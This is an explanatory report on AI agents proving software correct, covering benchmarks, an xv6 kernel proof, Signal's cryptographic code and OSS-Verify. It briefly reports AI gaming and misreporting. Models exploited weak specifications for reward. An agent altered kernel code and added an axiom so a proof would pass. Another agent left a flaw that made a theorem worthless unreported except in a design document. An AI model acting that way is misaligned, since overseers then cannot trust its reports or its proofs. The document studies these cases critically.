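For a harder test, the team built the AEGIS test set. A coding agent wrote Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and Aeneas translated them into Lean. The team accepted a translation only if it gave the same outputs as the Rust program on every test. Another agent then wrote theorems about the translated programs. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each theorem and proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It did best on edge cases, at 84.1%, and worst on explicit contracts, at 31.0%.

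Some of the failures involve very basic properties. EasyProver could not prove that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error. The translated program has eight loops, and the proof must track several positions in the list whose limits depend on one another.

AI also wrote the AEGIS theorems, and some of the 943 that remain open may be false. The team had removed those for which a quick search found a counterexample, but such a search can miss counterexamples. The success rate on provable theorems could therefore be higher than 52.7%. However, the programs are short and exclude hash tables, closures and most sharing of data, all of which are common in real software. Results under a 30-minute limit are also weak evidence about full-system proofs, on which agents can work for much longer.

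### What counts as solved

Some of the scores near 100% on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks, count disproofs as well as proofs. The best result was 4.9% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Harmonic later reported 96.8%, and another company, Logical Intelligence, reported 100%. Harmonic's figure consists of 160 proofs and 23 disproofs, according to the comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, so 12% of the statements were false as written. Disproofs are useful because they expose mistakes in the code or the specification, but they do not produce verified programs. EasyProver's 100% also counts disproofs.

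Scores also depend on which tasks are counted. On CLEVER, another benchmark of verified code, EasyProver resolved 79.0% of the 143 tasks that worked with its version of Lean, or 70.2% of all 161 tasks.

Most of these results come from the systems' own developers, including Amazon researchers for EasyProver and MAESTRO. As with the Fermat proof, anyone who has the finished proofs can check them, but they can't check what each success cost, how many attempts came before it, or which tasks the developers left out.

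Models may also have seen the answers in training. Xin and colleagues cannot rule this out for VeriSoftBench, which uses public repositories. They argue that memory alone cannot explain the results, since models do worse on theorems with long chains of definitions, but memorisation may still have raised the scores. AEGIS is less exposed to this problem because its theorems are new, although the underlying exercises are public. A memorised proof is still valid, so memorisation matters mainly when people use the scores to predict success on new code.

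Weak specifications, like the one that a zero-filling `copy` function satisfied, are a more serious problem. Tan trained models to write Dafny programs, using the verifier's result as the reward. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. Tan then filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work after seeing the verifier's errors. In this more reliable test, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

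### Writing the specification too

SWE-Proof, published in September 2026, covers the third task. Ma and colleagues took 500 real bug reports from Python projects and used AI agents to build a formal specification and a verified fix for each. One bug made Matplotlib, a charting library, sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the chart's bounds to contain every point and each side to touch at least one. Without the second condition, bounds that were far too large would be acceptable.

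They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help and ran hidden tests on its fixes. Where the model used a verifier, the figures are averages over Nagini, Lean and Velvet (a solver-backed tool built inside Lean).

| What the model had | Fixes that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% |
| The report and a verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 84.8% |
| The report and the location of the code to change | 88.2% |
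| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

Writing a specification and proving code against it brought no benefit, but a correct specification helped a great deal. The proofs were not the obstacle, because when Ma and colleagues also required an accepted proof that matched the submitted fix, the score with a correct specification fell by less than one point. That score was nearly the same in Lean (93.6%) and Nagini (95.0%), so the choice of tool now makes little difference on tasks of this size.

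Deciding what to prove is the hard part. In a separate test, AI reviewers accepted only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour in the bug report. A model can prove that its code meets such a specification and still leave the bug in place.

A correct specification helps, but the gain is hard to obtain in practice. The agents that wrote the reference specifications could see the fix and the hidden tests, which a programmer facing a new bug would not have. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for leaked hints, but a few still revealed slightly more than the bug report did. The fixes are also small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

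Ordinary tests can also miss a lot. AI reviewers searched for inputs on which Claude's unaided fixes behaved differently from the real ones, and found them for nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every hidden test. (Ma and colleagues report about a quarter because they divide by all 500 bugs.) Not every difference is a mistake, because a bug report may leave some behaviour open.

The specification problem is smaller for security than these figures suggest. Memory safety means the same thing in every program, so a model can state much of it without knowing what the program is for. For access rules, somebody still has to decide which users may read which files. Even for general properties such as memory safety, the proofs are not yet automatic, as the unfinished proof about merge sort shows.

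## An operating system kernel proved with AI agents

EasyProver's agents had 30 minutes for each theorem and no human help. Agents can finish far larger proofs when experts direct them for months. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to prove a whole operating system kernel correct in 102 days.

The kernel is xv6, part of a small Unix-like system written for teaching. It has only 6,657 lines of C and assembly, but it includes much of what makes kernels hard to get right. For example, several processor cores work at once, interrupts can arrive while the kernel itself is running, and files must survive a power cut. Most earlier teams verified kernels they had designed or redesigned for the purpose. xv6 was not designed for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it apart from fixing bugs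 and removing some debugging aids for students.

### A theorem about the console

The main theorem concerns the text that enters and leaves the machine through its console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the only reply the system can give is `hello world` or one of a few permitted errors, such as the shell failing to start `echo` because memory has run out. A great deal has to work for this to be true:

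1. The kernel starts up, sets up memory and runs the first program, `init`, which starts the shell.
2. The shell reads the line and asks the kernel for a copy of itself. The copy then asks the kernel to replace it with `echo`, which the kernel loads from the disk.
3. `echo` sends its words to the console through the kernel, while other cores and devices carry on with their own work.

A buffer overflow or a missing lock at any of these points could change the output, so the proof has to rule them out. The theorem holds across any number of power cuts, and it also covers several other commands, including `cat` and `grep`, and combinations of them through files and pipes.

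The user may also run an unverified program in a sandbox, which blocks certain requests to the kernel. The theorem then doesn't cover console output until the next restart, because the program could print anything, even a fake shell prompt. But it still guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel, or change any file except those it was handed already open. This guarantee matters more for security than the correct behaviour of `echo`, since an attacker's program will never come with a proof. The agents established it by proving that the kernel stays safe whatever instructions a user program contains.

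Knowing exactly what the theorem promises requires reading 4,627 lines of definitions, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem needed only two lines to state. Of the 4,627 lines, 1,591 describe the permitted results and most of the rest describe the machine. A further 21,212 lines contain the processor model.

### Proving the binary instead of the C code

The theorem is about the 41-kilobyte machine-code file that the build produces, running on a model of a RISC-V computer. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions, and its governing body, RISC-V International, has adopted a formal model of it written in the Sail language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the console and power cuts.

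Verifying the binary removes the need to trust the compiler, assembler and linker. It also suits a kernel because the C language doesn't define much of what a kernel does. For example, the kernel sets up page tables, which the processor uses to translate a program's addresses into physical memory addresses and to keep programs from accessing one another's data.

The proof therefore has to deal with whatever the compiler did. At one point xv6 works out a process's position in a table by dividing the difference between two addresses by 360, the size of each entry. GCC, the compiler, avoids the slow division by shifting the number to divide it by 8, then multiplying by a huge constant instead of dividing by 45. This works because processor arithmetic wraps round, here at 2⁶⁴. If numbers wrapped round at 256 instead, the constant would be 165. For example, 90 × 165 is 14,850, and subtracting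 58 × 256 leaves 2, which is 90 divided by 45. The xv6 proof includes a proof that GCC's version gives the right answer.

### Ownership of memory

When several cores are running, the proof must hold for every order in which their steps could interleave. Suppose a shared counter holds 5, and two cores each load the value, add one and store the result. If both load before either stores, both store 6 and one addition is lost. xv6 prevents this with a lock, a memory location that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when it is taken.

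There are too many interleavings to check one by one, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic. In this logic, a proof must show that a piece of code owns a memory location before the code may use it, and two pieces of code can't own the same location at once.

1. While the lock is free, ownership of the counter stays with the lock.
2. A core tries to take the lock with a single indivisible instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, and this one tries again. If it was 0, ownership of the counter passes to this core's proof.
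3. The core loads, adds and stores. Its proof can ignore every other core, because no other proof can own the counter.
4. To free the lock, the proof must give ownership back.

The project also shows how a failed proof can expose a bug. xv6 had two routes for sending text to the console, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. The agents proved each route correct separately. When they combined the proofs, they could not prove the main theorem, because both proofs assumed ownership of the same hardware buffer. This was a real bug, since two simultaneous writers could have overflowed the buffer.

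### Bugs in the kernel and in the model

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel and one in `grep`, which silently stopped searching when it met a line of 1,023 bytes or more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't report an exploit for any of them, but several would worry the owner of a real system:

- A program could create so many links to one file that the link count wrapped round to a negative number. Removing a link then crashed the kernel.
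- A program working inside a deleted directory could crash the kernel by asking for the parent directory, if that had been deleted too.
- After the kernel loaded a new program, the processor could still run leftover instructions from the program that had previously used the same memory.

Two more faults were in the description of the hardware. When a program uses a page of memory, the processor marks that page's entry in the page table. In the official Sail model, the processor wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid, so one core could restore access to memory that another had just taken away. The model's developers agreed that this was a fault. The second fault was in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. For a condition of the form "A and B", the translated model evaluated B, including its side effects, even when A was false.

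A proof does not reliably reveal errors in its assumptions, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also tested their model. They ran 77 small test programs on an emulator and, where the hardware allowed, on a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the disk model handled requests strictly in order, while the emulator sometimes reorders them. Their first model of shared memory also assumed too much order. Both errors made the proof easier than it should have been, and correcting them required reworking parts of the proof. At least two mismatches remain, both in the Sail model, which allows only one way of caching address translations and lets only the first core use one set of control registers.

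### Who did what

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, which together contain about three times as much text as their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer and mostly told an agent to finish a particular proof. The long ones settled design questions. The agents made about 500,000 tool calls over 2,153 hours of running time and produced 235 million output tokens, about 4% as many as the Fermat proof used. These figures are slightly low because about 9% of the session records are lost.

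The agents were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing the concepts that make specifications manageable. For the file system, they first wrote specifications about the raw contents of disk blocks, which became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. The proofs succeeded after the researchers made the agents introduce files, directories and a directory tree as abstract objects. Deciding which proof should own what, and when, also took human effort.

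Without a good design, an agent might add lemmas for days and get no closer to the goal. When this happened, Kaashoek and Zeldovich usually stopped the agent, threw the work away and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blamed these failures on not having fully understood the problem themselves when they set the task.

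In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, Lee and Kang (2026) divided the work the same way for a processor design. They wrote the initial specifications and invariants, and agents wrote most of the proofs.

Agents may also take over some of the design work. When one agent had spent two days failing to plan a proof about the disk cache, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had two other agents review its plans. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two more hours.

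Agents also need watching. One agent could not prove that xv6, when creating a file, picks a disk record that nothing else is using. On one attempt it changed the kernel's code to make the claim easier to prove, and on another it added an axiom, which an automatic list of axioms exposed. The claim was false because of a bug, which the agent had tried to work round without recognising it. When deleting a file, xv6 marked the file's record as free slightly too early, so another process could start using it before the deletion had finished.

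A worse flaw almost went unnoticed. For a while, the theorem about surviving power cuts assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, which made the theorem worthless. Rocq correctly accepted the proof, which was valid under that assumption. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

### What the theorem leaves out

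The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 and showed that it does respond, but there is still no proof of liveness, meaning that programs keep making progress. The kernel is also still designed to halt when it runs out of certain resources, which suggests that a hostile program might be able to stop the machine even though it can't take control.

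There is also no proof that one process cannot learn another's secrets. This is a serious omission for a system that runs untrusted programs, because an attacker who only wants to read a password may not need to corrupt anything.

The proof assumes a stricter memory model than the RISC-V standard requires, so the theorem does not cover chips that reorder memory operations more freely. xv6 is also a teaching system with very few devices, and Linux, at 40 million lines, is about 6,000 times as long.

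### Productivity compared with seL4

The table sets the xv6 proof beside the one for seL4.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of kernel code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Person-years | 20 | at most 0.56 |
| Lines of code per person-year | 435 | 11,900 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 725,000 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 109 |

The figure of 0.56 person-years counts two people, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, working for 102 days. They are the only authors, the recorded agent sessions are all theirs, and they thank others only for inspiration, feedback and funding. The figure assumes that both worked on nothing else, so the true amount is probably lower. They also spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions and rented several large computers.

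On these numbers, the xv6 project verified code about 27 times as fast as the seL4 project. The ratio falls to 15 if one excludes the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on reusable tools and libraries, and rises to 32 if one counts only the 7,500 lines of C that the seL4 proof covered. This range is rough because the projects differed in many other ways.

The xv6 result is more impressive than the original seL4 proof in some ways. The seL4 proof went only as far as the C code, for a kernel that runs on one core and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points, and it excluded direct memory access by devices such as disks. The xv6 proof reaches machine code and covers multiple cores, interrupts outside such chosen points, and direct memory access. It also covers seven user programs that are not included in the line count.

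The xv6 team also had advantages unrelated to AI. The seL4 team had been the first to show that such a proof was feasible. By 2026, a mature logic for concurrent programs (Iris) and a ready-made processor model were available. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had worked on verified file systems for more than a decade, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. Few teams could match that experience, and nobody has measured how fast the two would have worked without agents. They do say that proofs this detailed would have been prohibitive to write by hand, which seems right given their length.

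The comparison also can't show how effort grows with the amount of code, because xv6 is only slightly smaller than seL4. Before AI, effort seemed to grow with the square of the amount of code.

The 725,000 lines of proof cover only the kernel itself. The whole development has about 1.6 million lines, including 331,000 that tools generated and 264,000 about user programs. The proof is longer than seL4's partly because it deals with individual machine instructions. The agents also often spelled out steps that a person would leave to an automatic search, because this made the proofs faster to check. The extra length makes little work for people who don't read the proofs, but it adds computing time. A full build takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

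### Repairing and moving old proofs

Proofs about a binary break whenever the program changes, since even a small edit shifts addresses throughout the file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check, which required a change to the specification too.

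Most of these updates only moved addresses, so they aren't comparable with the change to seL4 that took about a person-year. Changes that affect every part of a proof are still hard for agents. When the researchers asked an agent to record in every specification which core was running, it began rewriting everything and never finished. They found that agents need much closer supervision to restructure old proofs than to write new ones.

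Proofs can also break when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a set of routines for moving data between buffers, which Ochem had proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for verified software. The proof failed in a newer version of the prover. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days, but an agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. This is a single small case, reported by an executive at AdaCore, which develops SPARK. It was also a favourable case, because the code already contained notes for the prover explaining why each step was correct.

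In a much larger test, Wang, Chen and colleagues (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026) translated the verified core of CompCert from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. The translation took about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. The first version of CompCert had taken about three person-years. The agents turned 149,000 lines of Rocq into 392,000 lines of Lean and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. The agents mostly used OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

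Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages and other interventions gave technical direction. This differs sharply from xv6, probably because CompCert's designers had already chosen the abstractions and found the arguments. Kaashoek and Zeldovich similarly found that when an agent translated their finished proof into Lean, the translation needed far less supervision than the original and was about half as long.

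Translation can introduce errors, however. Before the main proof work began, Wang and colleagues had other agents compare the Lean statements with the Rocq originals. The first review found that the translation had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which Lean would have accepted without any real proof. Later reviews found subtler errors. There is no proof that the final definitions match the originals, but testing provides strong evidence. The two compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared at the higher optimisation setting.

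Agents can also improve a verified program without losing its proof. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert to make the compiled programs run faster. On 29 small test programs, the optimised Lean version reduced running time by 11.7% compared with the original compiler, and the optimised Rocq version reduced it by 2.3%. The correctness theorem still held for both. The result is weak evidence that Lean suits agents better, because there was only one attempt in each language and the two compilers differed somewhat in speed at the start. It is better evidence that agents can optimise a verified compiler and repair its proof as they go.

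## The proof of Signal's cryptographic code

xv6 is a system for students, and few developers use CompCert. The Signal protocol, by contrast, encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind published machine-checked proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The work took four weeks. AI agents wrote the proofs, using a system called AlphaProof Code, from specifications that human experts had reviewed.

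*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The miTLS team had already verified a protocol implementation, but they wrote it to be verified, and few applications adopted it.

### Keys that change with every message

A Signal conversation starts with a handshake, PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a secret key. It works even if the recipient is offline, because the recipient's phone has already left the necessary information on a server, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains. A mechanism named the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the key. In simplified form, it works like this:

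1. Both phones hold the same chain key, k₁. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, turns k₁ into a message key m₁ and a new chain key k₂.
2. The sender's phone encrypts the first message with m₁, then deletes both m₁ and k₁. The next message uses k₂ in the same way.
3. Suppose a thief copies the phone's memory just before the fifth message and obtains k₅. The thief can compute m₅ and the later keys in this chain, but can't work backwards to m₄. This protection of past messages is forward secrecy.
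4. From time to time the phones make a fresh exchange of keys and mix the result into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to the phone can't follow the change, so new messages become safe again. This is post-compromise security.

The "triple" refers to an extra ratchet whose exchanges should withstand quantum computers, which could break the older kind.

A programming mistake can break these guarantees without any visible effect. If the code failed to delete k₁, every message would still arrive and decrypt correctly, so ordinary tests would pass. But a thief who had recorded the encrypted messages could use k₁ to read all of them up to the next fresh exchange. The protocol's design does require the deletion, so a proof would have to cover the code as well as the design to reveal the mistake.

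### From a processor model to a proof

The AlphaProof Code team worked on a compiled program, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with xv6. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model began by writing Lean definitions of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. The definition of `add x0, x1, x2`, for example, has to specify that register x0 receives the sum of x1 and x2, wrapped around at 2⁶⁴, and that the processor moves to the next instruction. The agents also had to describe memory, system calls and Linux processes.

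These definitions are in the trusted base. Testing exposed 35 discrepancies in the xv6 project's description of its machine, and a model written by AI agents needs at least as much scrutiny. The Signal proof also assumes that Linux behaves correctly, whereas the xv6 proof covered the operating system kernel.

People then worked with several AI models to write Signal's security goals as specifications in Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). This work took more effort than the proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

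The question is especially hard for secrecy. A useful specification has to describe an attacker. Proving that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original isn't enough, because a program that sent everything unencrypted would also satisfy that property. For forward secrecy, the specification might require that an attacker who can read and alter all network traffic, and who then steals k₅, still can't learn the fourth message.

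The agents then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the security of the protocol. These contain two kinds of proof:

- A symbolic proof treats messages as expressions and the underlying cryptography as perfect. An attacker who holds a message encrypted with key k can read it only by obtaining k. The proof shows that no sequence of permitted moves gives the attacker the secret.
- A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and allows the attacker to be any efficient program, including one that guesses. It shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its components.

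Computational proofs often replace a protocol's components with ideal versions, one at a time, until the attacker can do no better than blind guessing. Suppose the attacker has an advantage p over blind guessing against the real protocol, and ten replacements remove it. At least one replacement must then remove p/10 or more, so the attacker can tell the component it replaced from the ideal version. This contradicts the assumption that the component is secure.

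EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. The only proof against an attacker with a future quantum computer is symbolic, and it covers only the secrecy of the handshake. This is a weaker result because it assumes that the remaining cryptography is perfect. The protocol's published specification also does not claim that authentication would survive a quantum computer.

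The longest part of the work connected the protocol to the machine code, in about 5.3 million lines. The agents had to prove that the compiled program behaves as the specification requires when it runs on the AArch64 model. An attack on the program would then also be an attack on the protocol, which the earlier proofs had already ruled out. The two parts add up to the paper's total of about 6.5 million lines. (The summary of the announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million".)

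AlphaProof Code accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it proved the approved statement, so an agent couldn't succeed by weakening a theorem. Other agents audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, which is still a lot to read.

The guarantee depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, almost exactly as many as for xv6. Lean can't check whether these are faithful, so the experts' review of the specifications is a more important safeguard than the agents' audit.

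### Putting two old bugs back

To test whether the theorems distinguished secure code from insecure code, the team also restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate test version of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem.

The agents proved that the flawed versions were insecure, which is better evidence than some of the coverage suggests. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that the system identified the flaws and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". That wording could describe a mere failure to find a proof, which would be little evidence of a flaw, since EasyProver failed on a merge sort that may be correct.

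The test is mainly useful for showing that the specifications are stronger than the one that the zero-filling `copy` function satisfied. The Signal theorems rule out at least two mistakes that real programmers made.

The test is much weaker evidence about mistakes nobody has thought of. The team knew both bugs in advance, and two cases are too few to estimate how many other bugs the theorems would exclude. Both cases concerned the symbolic theorems, so they don't test the computational ones. The test also wouldn't reveal a contradiction among the assumptions, because contradictory assumptions would let Lean accept both a proof that the old code is insecure and a proof that the new code is secure.

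### A small program linked to the library

The team verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. Tom's Hardware describes the result as a complete formal proof of the code behind Signal's encryption, but the proof leaves out the rest of the library, including key generation. Leaving out key generation is an important gap because an attacker who can predict a phone's keys doesn't need to break the protocol.

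The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components, such as the functions for encrypting a block of data, behave as described. A bug in one of them could make a real conversation insecure even though every theorem about the protocol was correct.

Strictly, the theorem holds only for the file that the team verified. A Signal user's phone runs an app that Signal built separately, and a different compiler version or setting can produce different machine code from the same source. The theorem is still strong evidence about the source code that the two programs share, but Kohli and Chaudhuri slightly overstated the result when they wrote that the proofs cover the exact code running on devices. ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp's encryption, although the proof would not cover any app that uses its own implementation of the protocol.

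The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a malicious version of Signal with extra code that copies each message, which would leak messages even if the encryption worked perfectly. An attacker can also sometimes work out a key from how long an operation takes, and none of the four guarantees that Chaudhuri and colleagues list is about timing.

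The agents found no new flaws in the code they examined, whereas the xv6 project found 11 bugs. One likely reason is that many experts had already studied Signal's code, and some parts already had proofs. The benefit to Signal was therefore greater confidence, which its chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work had given him. A similar project would probably find more flaws in software that has had less scrutiny.

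UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google did the work for Signal free of charge and has not disclosed what it cost. Nine people wrote the paper. If all of them worked on it full time for the four weeks, that would be about 0.7 person-years, close to the figure for xv6. But other people may have contributed, the four weeks may not include building AlphaProof Code, and the computing bill could be large. Until the cost is known, the work demonstrates a capability but does not show that it is repeatable.

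### Earlier proofs for Signal

UA.News also reports that Signal's earlier verification work made the project faster. Signal did part of that work with Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR, the new quantum-resistant ratchet. The proofs run automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, and report an error if the change breaks an invariant and could make the program crash. Ruling out such crashes is a weaker guarantee than message secrecy, but Signal's engineers maintain the proofs as part of their normal work. AlphaProof Code's much larger proofs have not yet been shown to be maintainable as the library changes.

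A company skilled in verification can still release unsafe code. In February 2026 Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) criticised Cryspen's response to six vulnerabilities in its libraries. The two most severe were in hpke-rs, a library that one of Signal's own packages uses. One broke forward secrecy, and the other caused the library to reuse a nonce, a number it must never use twice with the same key. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its account needs some caution, but it reports that Cryspen later adopted its fixes. Users of a partly verified system need to know which parts the proofs cover.

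A larger public effort, Signal Shot, was under way before Google's announcement. In a June presentation, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO, 2026) described it as a joint project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which the physicist Max Tegmark represents. The partners aim to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. The plan Tegmark presented starts with abstract models of PQXDH, the ratchets and the attacker.

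Signal Shot relies partly on shared tools, including CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. Kohli and Chaudhuri, who announced Google's result, both sit on CSLib's steering committee, so the two efforts have people in common. The AlphaProof Code paper, however, has only Google employees as authors.

The main technical difference is that Signal Shot uses Aeneas to translate the Rust source into Lean, while Google's team verified machine code. A proof about the source depends on the translation and the compiler being correct, but it doesn't have to be redone for every new build, and it can apply to phones with different processors. Signal would benefit from having both kinds of proof.

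### SymCrypt and the price of a line

Microsoft has been verifying the kind of low-level component that Google's proof assumes is correct. It is proving that new Rust code in SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, matches the published standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that this is difficult because cryptographic code, heavily optimised for particular processors, rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard.

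A small example shows the problem. ML-KEM, a standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, does arithmetic modulo 3,329, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by 3,329. Division is slow, and on some processors its timing can reveal secrets. A programmer can avoid it because 20,159/2²⁶ is very nearly 1/3,329:

1. To reduce a number a, multiply it by 20,159 and drop the last 26 binary digits. The result, t, should be the number of times that 3,329 goes into a.
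2. Subtract 3,329 × t from a to get the remainder.
3. For a = 10,000, this gives t = 3 and a remainder of 13, which is correct.
4. For a = 153,133, it gives t = 46 when the right answer is 45, so the remainder comes out as −1.

The shortcut is correct for every a below 153,133. It fails on only 15 of the whole numbers below 200,000, so random tests could easily miss them. To prove the code correct, the programmer would have to show that a always stays below 153,133 at that point in the program. The standard specifies the correct result, which is the remainder when a is divided by 3,329.

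| Project | Code | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cryspen's work with Signal | Core of the new ratchet, in Rust | Invariants that prevent crashes |
| Signal Shot (planned) | libsignal, in Rust | The protocol, then its implementation |
| AlphaProof Code | One AArch64 program linked to libsignal | Security of two-person conversations, assuming sound components |
| SymCrypt | Cryptographic components, in Rust | Agreement with published standards |

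The SymCrypt proofs reportedly total about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines, at a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. seL4 took about half a working day per line, which would cost hundreds of dollars at a specialist's salary. This appears to be an enormous fall in cost, though the SymCrypt figure may cover only AI usage and not the work of the people who wrote the specifications and supervised the project, in which case the fall is smaller. The figure is also a poor guide to the cost of verifying software that has no published standard.

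Signal itself was reportedly verified even more cheaply, in half a day for under $500. The source paper and the scope of the proof are unclear, so this claim can't support a comparison with Google's work. The price would be plausible for a limited set of properties, since $500 would pay for attempts at more than 3,000 tasks at the 15 cents per task that Yao reported for short Lean programs. The same price would be far more surprising for a proof that connects message secrecy to machine code.

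### Why cryptography comes early

People were verifying cryptographic code well before AI agents could help. *Project Everest*, a large effort to build verified components for secure web traffic, received funding in 2016. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites EverCrypt, a fast verified library from 2020. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) cites a machine-checked proof from 2024 that ML-KEM is both secure and correct. AI agents working on cryptography can therefore build on existing definitions and techniques, which helped greatly in VeriSoftBench.

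An encryption or hashing function may also be only a few hundred lines long, and it depends on little other code. It changes slowly because everyone who uses a standard must get the same results, so a finished proof stays useful for years.

Published standards specify much of what the code should do, just as Mathlib's definitions specified what a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to show. These standards help more with components than with whole protocols. ML-KEM's standard defines the right output for every input, but the AlphaProof Code team still had to decide what an attacker could do and what made a conversation secure. The team found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature", so even well-studied protocols may lack descriptions precise enough for a proof.

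Finally, flaws in cryptographic code can do enough harm to justify the expense of proving it correct. Microsoft notes that a single arithmetic slip or missing bounds check can undermine a sound design, and one library may protect a great many systems. Kleppmann's argument that proofs cost more than the bugs they prevent is therefore weakest for this kind of code. Most software has fewer users to share the cost and no standard to start from. Chaudhuri, quoted in *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* in The Indian Express, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

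However, other parts of a system are usually easier to attack than its cryptography. The Indian Express reports no publicly known case of hackers reading Signal messages in transit by breaking the protocol. An attacker would probably try the phone's operating system or another app first, and neither has a proof like this one.

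## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Phone apps and operating systems use open-source libraries to read images, compressed files and other data that may come from an attacker. Few of these libraries have a published standard as exact as ML-KEM's, so somebody has to decide what a proof about them should show. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, avoided most of this work in their OSS-Verify project by reusing the libraries' existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 libraries.

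### From a fuzz harness to a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has at least one fuzz harness, which might, for example, call the library to decode the fuzzer's generated bytes as an image.

OSS-Verify replaces the many fuzzing runs with one proof about every input up to a size limit. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique by fuzzing researchers in Singapore, describe how it works:

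1. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, the processor standard that the xv6 proof also used.
2. For C and C++ code, it switches on two testing tools, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. These add checks that crash the program when it makes a forbidden memory access or does something that the language leaves undefined.
3. It combines the program with Theorem's formal semantics of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
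4. Claude writes a proof of this statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

With the added checks, nobody has to write a memory-safety specification for each function. If the faulty `copy` loop wrote one byte too many, the check would stop the program there, so a proof that the program never crashes also rules out that overflow. But the theorem doesn't cover memory errors that the tools miss. For example, AddressSanitizer doesn't normally detect a write that runs over from one field of a data structure into the next.

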